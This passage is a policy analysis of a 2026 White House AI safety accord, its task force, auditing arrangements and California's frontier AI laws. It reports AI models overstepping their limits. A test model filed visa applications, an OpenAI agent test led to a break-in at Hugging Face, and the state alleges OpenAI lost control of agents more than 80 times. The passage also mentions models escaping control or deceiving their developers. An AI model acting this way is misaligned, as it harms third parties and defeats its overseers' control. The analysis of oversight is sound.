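Six business leaders signed the accord: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI now belongs to SpaceX. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came to the lunch in the East Room. Lisa Su, who runs the rival chipmaker AMD, also came, but AMD did not sign.

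Microsoft and Amazon did not sign either, although both had joined the 2023 pledges and Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. Musk's company is the only one of the six that had made no promises in 2023.

NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions no consumer, labour or civil rights group at the meeting. Some may have attended, but evidently none took part in the signing. In 2023 the vice president at least met such groups separately, nine days before the first companies made their pledges.

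The public could see more of this agreement than of the August testing framework, which the White House had kept private. Trump posted the text, the signatures and a seating chart on his social media site that evening, and he and several executives spoke to reporters, though the discussion was private. Trump said the executives had also agreed to support schools or reduce energy costs in places where they build data centres, but the accord's four commitments do not include that promise.

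### The four commitments

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them as follows.

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover hacking and biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
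2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The layers make sense together because each is supposed to catch failures in the one before it. OpenAI's monitoring tool had raised an alert weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but staff let the test continue. An internal team with the authority to stop the test might have corrected that mistake, but better monitoring would not have.

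Each layer also depends on the company, which hires the internal team and pays the auditor. The board committee's independence varies by company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so a director who insisted on delaying an important model would be relying on the goodwill of the person who wanted to release it. Ordinary shareholders have less say at two other signatories, because a trust can elect most of Anthropic's board and a nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors.

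NPR points out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. As with the 2023 pledges, a company could therefore keep its word and change very little. The accord still improves on those pledges in one respect. It gives every signatory the same job to fill and makes the board responsible for what follows, whereas the 2023 pledges called for outside testing without specifying who would do it.

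The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord states that turning the four steps into law may make sense "over time".

### What "morally binding" leaves unenforced

Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding". Courts enforce a constitution, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord. The accord would give no agency the power to fine a company that never hired an auditor, and nobody would have a duty to tell the public if an auditor found a serious fault and the board ignored it.

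Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. These agencies pursue crimes and foreign threats, which do not include skipping a safety audit.

The companies do have reasons to comply. A broken promise would embarrass them and might cause trouble under consumer protection law. They also have to consider the president's displeasure. Within the previous eight months, his administration had barred Anthropic from military work and forced it to take two models offline, so a signatory could reasonably fear consequences for ignoring the accord.

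Fear of the president is a poor substitute for enforcement. Under a published rule, a company knows what it must do and what will happen if it doesn't. Without one, if the administration punished a signatory that had also criticised it, citizens could not tell whether the punishment was for neglecting safety or for annoying an official.

Duball calls the accord a stopgap while Congress remains at an impasse. Speaker Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was hard to reach. The speed he describes is a good reason not to write detailed tests into a statute, but a much weaker reason to oppose a law that requires an annual outside audit and lets an agency update what the auditors examine.

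### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, the group that is supposed to carry the accord forward, on the weekend after the signing. Trump chose four officials to lead it:

- **Jay Clayton**, the director of national intelligence, is chair. He ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets, during Trump's first term.
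- **Emil Michael**, a vice chair, is the Pentagon undersecretary who negotiated with Anthropic over the military's use of Claude.
- **Scott Kupor**, a vice chair, became head of the federal personnel office in 2025 after a career at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.
- **Andrew Ferguson**, a vice chair, is a lawyer whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending on 12 February 2027. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models and accountability for them.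 Presidents can appoint business executives to this council, so its members' ties to AI companies will matter when people judge the report.

Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Stan also cites a Bloomberg report that the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

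### The visa applications and the reporting system

The task force got its first case before it had a charter, when a State Department spokesman disclosed that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The task force responded by telling AI companies to report and immediately correct any "rogue" behaviour by their products. Its leaders warned that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the industry.

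This sounds stricter than "self-policing", and officials did react quickly to a mistake that affected the government itself. But a workable reporting duty needs more than a warning, because companies have to know which events count, how many hours they have to report them, and what happens if they don't. A model that fills in a government form during a test clearly ought to count. It is less clear whether a company should report a model that tried and failed to reach the internet, although such attempts may be the most useful early warnings.

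Michael will build the permanent reporting system. Officials want it to warn them early of security breaches, hacks, and jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards). The choice of Michael is awkward because Anthropic is still in court against his department. The company would be reporting its own failures to an official who might use them to argue that the company is a security risk.

American aviation avoids this problem by letting pilots report their own safety mistakes to NASA, which runs the system for the aviation regulator but has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and anyone can search them. An AI equivalent could send reports to government scientists first and publish summaries later. It would still need exceptions for serious accidents, so that a company could not escape responsibility for a harmful break-in by reporting it.

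### The deadlines of December and January

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, Clayton, the three vice chairs and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios met representatives of the six companies and agreed on some dates. The table combines the schedule in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) with a detail from The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026).

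| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 December 2026 | Draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic internal standards for its controls into force |
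| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene its committee of independent directors to check how well it is keeping the accord |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. It adds some, because a company that has no auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline it agreed to in public. Without a deadline, a company could go years without hiring an auditor and still not have broken its promise.

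The schedule is less demanding than it looks, however, because it sets no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor hired on 31 December would have only a month to examine highly complex software before the board committee met, so directors will probably review compliance by relying on what management tells them. The White House also described that meeting in weaker terms. In the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, the companies "committed" to minimum standards but only "will aim" to have the committee meet.

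The dates are in a sensible order. The last deadline falls 12 days before the task force's period ends, so officials can see whether six wealthy companies have kept fairly easy promises before deciding whether promises are enough.

Officials and companies also used the December meeting to reassure the public about cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. Recent discoveries by AI companies had made people worry about it. The task force and the six companies jointly repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be correct, but the companies that made the discoveries helped to reassure the public about them, and if the assessment turns out to be wrong, people will have reason to doubt both the companies and the government next time.

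### What an outside auditor could see and publish

The external auditor is the only one of the four layers that involves anyone outside the company. How much the public gains depends on what auditors may examine and publish, which the accord leaves each auditor to settle with the company that hires it. Two signatories had made such arrangements by November.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six employees of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

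In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works on agreed subjects and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

Suppose an assessor discovers that staff routinely ignore alerts from the system that monitors models during tests. The consequences would differ as follows.

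| Arrangement | What the assessor could do with the finding |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Publish it, perhaps without details that would help someone evade the monitoring |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Publish it if monitoring is within the agreed subjects, possibly after a delay |
| The accord's minimum | Report it to the board committee, with no requirement that the public ever hears of it |

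Delaying an assessor's report can leave people using a model before they learn of its problems. If an assessor finished a report in March and OpenAI released the model in April, readers who got the report in June would already have been using the model for two months.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but overstates its power, because bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only describe what it finds. However, bank examiners usually have to keep their findings confidential, so METR may be able to tell the public more.

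It is also unclear who is qualified to do this work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that careful auditors need protection from careless competitors who undercut them. Both writers' firms sell audits, so strict rules about who may audit AI could bring them business, and could also shut out small research groups that understand the models better.

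They are right about the underlying problem, though. A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In finance, Enron's collapse in 2001 destroyed confidence in auditors who depended on their clients, and the next year Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. The accord includes no equivalent oversight. One way to provide it would be official approval of outside checkers, an idea California has taken up in the form of verification bodies.

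### The argument over self-policing

Trump's main argument for self-policing is that outsiders lack the necessary knowledge. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he told reporters. He also sees AI as a winner-take-all race with China, and on the day of the signing he promised never to "stifle" the technology.

The companies presented the accord as compatible with their business. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Huang as saying that "safety is how trust is earned", and reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But he and Amodei, two of the six signatories, both described the accord as only a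 start, and Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies get to decide how much oversight they will have. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution, argues that the accord leaves them free to define its scope and scale. Before the signing, Wheeler had written in *The empty national AI policy framework* that "Power does not regulate itself" and that the question was whether the powerful or democratic institutions would write the rules. Google, Amazon and Meta give money to Brookings, but Wheeler's position is unlikely to reflect their influence.

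The disagreement is partly about knowledge and partly about incentives. Trump is right that the companies know their models best, and a rule written without their help would probably be bad. But CAISI already tests models, and METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, so outsiders can "get into these models" when companies let them. The difficulty of examining models is a reason to hire more experts and give them access, but not a reason to give the company the final say on what they find.

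Wheeler's argument about incentives is harder to answer. Each company gains by releasing a model before its competitors, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race among developers would reduce the risks.

A defender of the accord could reply that AI companies have a reason to police each other, because one company's disaster would damage all the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and many experts credit it with making the industry safer. But unlike AI companies, nuclear companies had a government regulator that could close their plants, and they seldom competed for the same customers.

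Other reactions were more favourable. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it "in many ways a positive step" but noted that it left other questions open.

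Wheeler's side also sees a role for company expertise. At a G7 summit earlier in 2026, AI executives had proposed sharing some oversight duties with governments through a common process for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer on two conditions, that governments and civil society took part and that the standards were enforceable. The accord includes neither condition.

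### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

A self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government supervisor, would be one way to meet both conditions. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, expects the task force to let the six companies create one. He reads the accord's clause about regular meetings as an important concession by Trump, who had suggested a week before the signing that the Justice Department would watch the industry closely.

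In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Nguyen takes as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Clayton supervised FINRA when he ran the SEC.

FINRA is a private nonprofit organisation, but it has considerable power:

- **Membership.** More than 3,000 brokerage firms belong to it. A firm that wants to sell securities to the public generally has to join.
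- **Public directors.** Its board includes people from the industry and people from outside it, and the outsiders have more seats.
- **Rules and penalties.** It inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or expel them. Expulsion usually puts a broker out of business.
- **A government supervisor.** FINRA has to submit its rules to the SEC, which invites public comments and can reject them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

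Members' fees, rather than taxes, pay for most of this. FINRA also runs BrokerCheck, a free website where anyone can look up a broker's disciplinary history. A similar site for AI could show which companies had passed their audits and which had reported incidents.

FINRA's record is mixed. It inspects far more brokers than the SEC could with its own staff, and it typically collects tens of millions of dollars in fines a year. But in 2009 a committee of its board found that it had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's fraud, which cost investors billions, despite several warnings. The SEC had also missed signs of that fraud and of Bernard Madoff's larger one, so having a government supervisor did not guarantee that fraud would be caught.

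Investor advocates have complained that brokers could get customers' complaints erased from BrokerCheck too easily, and FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023. Critics also dislike the secrecy of FINRA, which is not a federal agency and so is not subject to the Freedom of Information Act. Some brokers worry instead that a private body has too much power over them. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

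Nguyen writes that no one will trust the six companies if they define safety and choose who judges it. He would start with the companies but add other members, including hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These added members would advise on standards and, if the companies rejected their advice, could object publicly or appeal to an official chosen by the task force. A national laboratory would help decide which security dangers to measure, and civil society groups would choose an organisation to speak for them about harms such as those to children. He would also give allied governments' testing institutes a forum for comment.

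| | FINRA | The accord | Nguyen's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 firms, which have to join to do business | Six companies, by choice | Six companies at first, then users of AI, laboratories and public-interest groups |
| The public's part | Majority of seats on the board | None specified | Advice, with a right to object or appeal |
| Government's part | The SEC reviews rules and penalties | The task force meets the companies and agrees on dates | Voluntary guidance, an official to hear appeals, and perhaps stronger powers later |
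| Penalty for breaking a rule | Fine, suspension or expulsion | None specified | Depends on whether the president or Congress adds one |

Nguyen's proposal would be much better than the accord alone, but it lacks the feature he credits for FINRA's legitimacy, which is public directors who can outvote the industry. His public-interest groups could only advise the industry and then complain. A complaint might still work if journalists took it up. The appeal to an official is also valuable, but it would be worth less if that official had already promised to let the industry lead.

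Membership is an even bigger difference. Brokers fear expulsion because the law requires them to be members. If an AI company could do business without belonging to the organisation, expelling it would free it from the rules. With only six founding members, a company's five closest rivals would decide whether to punish it. They might be too harsh because they wanted its customers, or too lenient because they expected to need a favour later.

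A small group of competitors may also agree on things that have little to do with safety. Huang said at the White House that developers were "moving together as one". That is reassuring if they are agreeing not to release dangerous models, but they could also agree on requirements that a start-up could never afford. Antitrust law restricts such agreements, though courts have sometimes exempted parts of the securities industry because the SEC supervises them. An AI organisation would probably need Congress to give it a supervisor with real powers and set clear limits on what its members could agree to.

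An existing group may take on part of this role first. Faisal (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association whose members scored highest on the 2023 pledges. That would be convenient for both sides, but an association that represents companies is a poor starting point for a body meant to discipline them, unless it gains public directors and a supervisor before it starts writing rules.

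### What the accord might do for trust

Politicians, executives and experts reacted to the accord within hours, but their reactions don't show whether it reassured anyone else. Although Zuckerberg spoke of building public confidence, none of the four commitments involves measuring it. The accord's effect on trust can therefore only be predicted, and earlier experiments support different predictions.

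The Belgian experiment gives little reason for optimism, because consulting only business did not impress citizens. The seven-country experiment is more encouraging, because its participants cared more about a rule's aim than about who wrote it, and the accord's aim is safety. But outside an experiment, people have to judge that aim for themselves. Americans who heard about the accord on the evening news may also have heard that day's report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed security warnings.

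## California's expert report, laws and safety standards

California turned expert advice into law, while the White House relied on promises. Between 2024 and 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill, signed a milder one, and then called for powers that in some respects go beyond those in the bill he had vetoed. Five of the six companies that signed the accord have their headquarters in California, so the state's rules can affect models that people use everywhere.

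### The vetoed bill and the expert group

In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. Developers of the most expensive models would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. They would also have been liable for the worst disasters. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025) calls the liability provision modest because it covered only mass casualties or damage of more than about $500 million.

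OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them for anything risky. He accepted that California might need its own rules but wanted them to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

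He sought that evidence from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Tino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. They were more independent than company staff would have been, but Li, at least, was not neutral. She had publicly criticised SB 1047 before the veto and ran an AI start-up.

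### What the experts recommended

The group published a draft in March 2025. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group asked lawmakers to consider making companies disclose risks and weaknesses, having independent third parties evaluate models, protecting whistleblowers, and assessing the need for a system to tell the government about harmful models.

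All four would narrow the information gap between officials and companies. Under this approach, companies disclose information first, and lawmakers can make stricter rules once they know more. Whistleblowers and outside evaluators matter because a company that expects its disclosures to lead to stricter rules has a reason to disclose little.

Members of the public could comment on the draft, and the group issued its final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June. The Governor of California's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) described this as "robust public participation", but gave neither the number of commenters nor an example of a passage they had changed. The final version kept the draft's four main ideas. In the clearest change, the experts warned that signs of models helping novices with weapons, or escaping human control, had grown since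 March. New research, rather than public comments, could explain this change.

Stein and Harris, who both worked with a Californian organization that campaigns for technology laws, complained that the report did not really discuss liability. They feared that lawmakers would expect Newsom to veto any new liability bill, and compared his use of an expert group to the delaying tactics of tobacco companies.

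That comparison is unfair, because a law based on the report passed within three months. But the complaint about liability was justified. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even when no official understands its product, and it lets injured people be heard without an invitation from the governor. However, victims may struggle to prove that a model caused their loss, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. The report could have weighed these points.

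### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

- **Safety frameworks.** Each large developer publishes an account of how it identifies, assesses and reduces major risks. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises California's lawmakers, notes that the framework must also describe how the company governs itself and how it follows recognised standards.
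- **Incident reports.** Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent threat, they have 24 hours to tell the authorities.
- **Whistleblower protection.** A company may not punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers or violations.
- **Penalties.** The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

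Three of these come fairly directly from the expert report. But SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. A developer must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, and it may truthfully report that it used none.

The act fixes the main weakness of the 2023 pledges by requiring a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so breaking a promise can now lead to a lawsuit. But the company still chooses what to promise, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. The maximum penalty of $1 million is also small, equal to 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

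Californians can read the frameworks, but the California Legislature exempted incident reports and whistleblower reports from the state's public records law. Some of this secrecy protects employees and keeps hackers from learning about weaknesses. Starting in 2027, the emergency office will publish yearly summaries without company names, so residents will be able to see what each company promised and roughly how often incidents happened, but not which companies had them.

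The definition of a critical incident is narrow too. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, an incident generally counts only if the model deceives its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that the law did not require a report, even though most people would expect an incident law to cover that kind of event.

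### How companies and campaigners shaped the act

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) approved an earlier version by 10 votes to 0, and its staff wrote in September that later changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

In July, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill protected contractors as well as employees and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. The final act did neither. Removing protection for contractors mattered because they do much of the testing of AI models.

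Companies again disagreed about the bill. Trade associations argued that the federal government should set safety rules. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat a company as compliant if it had joined the European Union's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. The final act contains a narrower version of OpenAI's proposal, which lets the emergency office accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard.

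That outcome is less one-sided than capture theory would predict. Developers won concessions, but the state still imposed duties that most of the industry had resisted. It helped that the companies disagreed with one another and that anyone could compare successive versions of the bill. People outside the talks could not do this with the August testing framework in Washington.

SB 53 may turn out to matter less in court than older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it withheld details. OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same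 problem and that it had been open about its own, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other groups had used the same unfair competition law against OpenAI and four of its rivals in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Without a liability law for AI, both the state and the campaigners have had to rely on laws written for other purposes.

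### Independent verification under SB 813

By September 2026 Newsom had signed two laws that could provide the outside checks that SB 53 lacks. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

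Newsom's advisers have since recommended that the state license the verifiers. With licences, the arrangement would work roughly like this:

1. An organisation shows the state that it has the necessary expertise and is independent of the companies it will examine.
2. A developer gives a licensed verifier access to its model, staff and records.
3. The verifier tests the model, checks the developer's safeguards against a standard, and reports what it finds.
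4. The state revokes the licence of a verifier that loses its independence or does poor work.

Under the accord, auditors need only the company's approval. Requiring auditors to have a licence would at least stop a company from hiring a friendly consultant with no experience of frontier models. The state would also not have to recruit hundreds of specialists on government salaries.

But a developer that picks its own verifier could still look for a lenient one, even if most licensed verifiers were strict. The strict ones would then have a reason to relax their standards to avoid losing business. As first introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have made a favourable result even more valuable by giving verified companies a defence against some injury lawsuits.

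Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Profit isn't the only reason for this pressure, because even a nonprofit like METR can't evaluate a company that refuses to give it access.

Newsom's advisers suggested that the state consider assigning verifiers itself. An experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues in Gujarat, India, offers good evidence for this approach. Factories there had to hire pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For one group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone recheck their readings. These auditors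 reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, assignment alone might have less effect. AI safety is also harder to measure than factory emissions. Still, California would be wise to adopt all three changes.

Another recommendation may work against this one. The advisers proposed funding CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, through a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. A company that bought a longer and more thorough audit would pay a larger surcharge.

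### The September order and the November proposals

On 18 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both verification laws and asked for advice on stronger ones. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that the order also advanced the idea of an emergency "kill switch" and called on the federal government to regulate AI more strictly.

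The state published 85 pages of recommendations on 18 November. The table compares the main ones with SB 53.

| Subject | SB 53 | November proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | The company writes its own and must follow them | The state sets minimum standards for all AI companies |
| Outside checks | The company discloses whether it used any | Compulsory during training, development and use |
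| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Report within 48 hours, with more kinds of incident covered |
| Whistleblowers | Certain employees | Contractors and former employees as well |
| Emergency shutdown | No such power | The company proves it can shut a model down, and the state can order it to |
| AI that designs AI | The company summarises risks from its internal use of models | The company discloses the computing power it uses for this, and the state can cap the practice |

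The government agency that wrote the report consulted four experts and the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The experts were Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under Biden; Rob Reich of Stanford, a former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; and Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter manager who worked in the Obama White House. Hadfield has argued since 2019 for licensed private regulators, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

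This group took two months, compared with nine for the 2025 group. But the announcement mentions no draft for public comment, so residents had less opportunity to influence the stricter proposals than the milder ones. The state could have collected comments through Engaged California, its online forum for asking residents about policy.

The timetable depends on politicians who were not in office when Newsom gave the order. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom said on 1 December he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for laws not yet passed. Newsom would have liked a special session, since ordinary bills passed in 2027 would normally take effect only in January 2028. Wolffe thought Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, would probably be the one to decide whether to call it.

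The new legislature met on 7 December, and members introduced two bills based on similar ideas, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would have state-assigned evaluators examine large developers and would let the emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 would make developers publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. The emergency office could limit the share that goes to frontier research.

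AB 1 would require developers to deal with severe risks before using a model internally, so unlike the federal review, it could cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

An emergency power to shut down models would carry the same danger as the federal order that took Anthropic's Fable offline. California officials might act on weak evidence, or against a company that had annoyed the governor. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by defining an emergency in the statute, requiring officials to publish their reasons within days, and giving the company a quick court hearing. A shutdown order would do little to stop people from running a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

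### Who welcomed the proposals

Most of the published reactions were favourable, partly because the governor's office collected them. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a page of tributes, appeared the day after the report. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Jay Shooster of Citizen Safe AI as saying that Newsom could become one of the most important people in history if the proposals became law. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the detailed guidance on emergency shutdowns. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, wanted the governor to act at once. These groups know the subject well, but they had wanted such rules for years, so their approval is weak evidence of how other Californians feel.

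Tino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the 2025 expert group and had since become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Nothing suggests that a future job influenced his advice, and governments need advisers who understand the industry. But citizens who already suspected that experts and companies belonged to the same small circle would see this as confirmation. Barring the state's advisers from working for frontier developers for a year or two after they serve would help, though some good candidates would then turn down the role.

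Microsoft went further in December with a paper calling for government evaluation of advanced models and legal limits on their most dangerous abilities. Companies that already pay for extensive testing may welcome a law that makes their competitors do the same, as Stigler's theory would predict, but that is no reason to reject the rules if the tests are worth doing.

Party politics may limit how many people the proposals reassure. Three of the four experts had worked for Democratic administrations, and many commentators expect Newsom to run for president. On 30 September, the day after Trump signed the accord and told agencies to call AI "super intelligence", Newsom signed an order declaring that California would call it artificial intelligence. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the order alongside new protections for workers,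 including a ban on firing people solely on the advice of AI. The joke probably pleased Newsom's supporters. Most Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but the joke made it easier for them to see Californian safety rules as an attack on the president.

### Washington's attempts to override state laws

Members of Congress have tried several times to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. California's experts released their final report while Congress was debating this moratorium. According to GovTech, they argued that good state policies could meet local needs and still leave room for federal action. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

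Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, but this one created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state rules, especially those on how companies develop models.

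The latest proposal in Congress is narrower than the 2025 moratorium. The Great American AI Act, a draft with sponsors from both parties, would set up a federal framework and, for three years, preempt state laws specifically about developing AI models. As of early December nobody had formally introduced it, and a new Congress begins on 3 January. As written, it could block parts of AB 1 and SB 27, but it probably wouldn't affect laws that apply to all businesses, such as the one Bonta is using against OpenAI.

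If Congress paired preemption with strong federal rules, citizens in every state would gain protection. But weak federal rules would free companies from California's stricter ones for three years, and many of the companies' own employees say AI research may be automated in that time.

### Patchwork or local voice

Companies complain that 50 sets of state rules would be confusing and costly. Comparing New York's law with California's is one way to judge how serious this problem is. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but New York's requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in New York's financial regulator will oversee the developers from 2027.

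A company could meet both deadlines by reporting everything within 72 hours, which should be little burden for a business with revenue above $500 million. The complaint would be stronger if states made incompatible demands. If California and New York assigned different evaluators to a new model, and each wanted exclusive use of it for a month before release, the company would lose two months, and the second evaluator might find nothing new. States could avoid most of this delay by recognising one another's evaluators.

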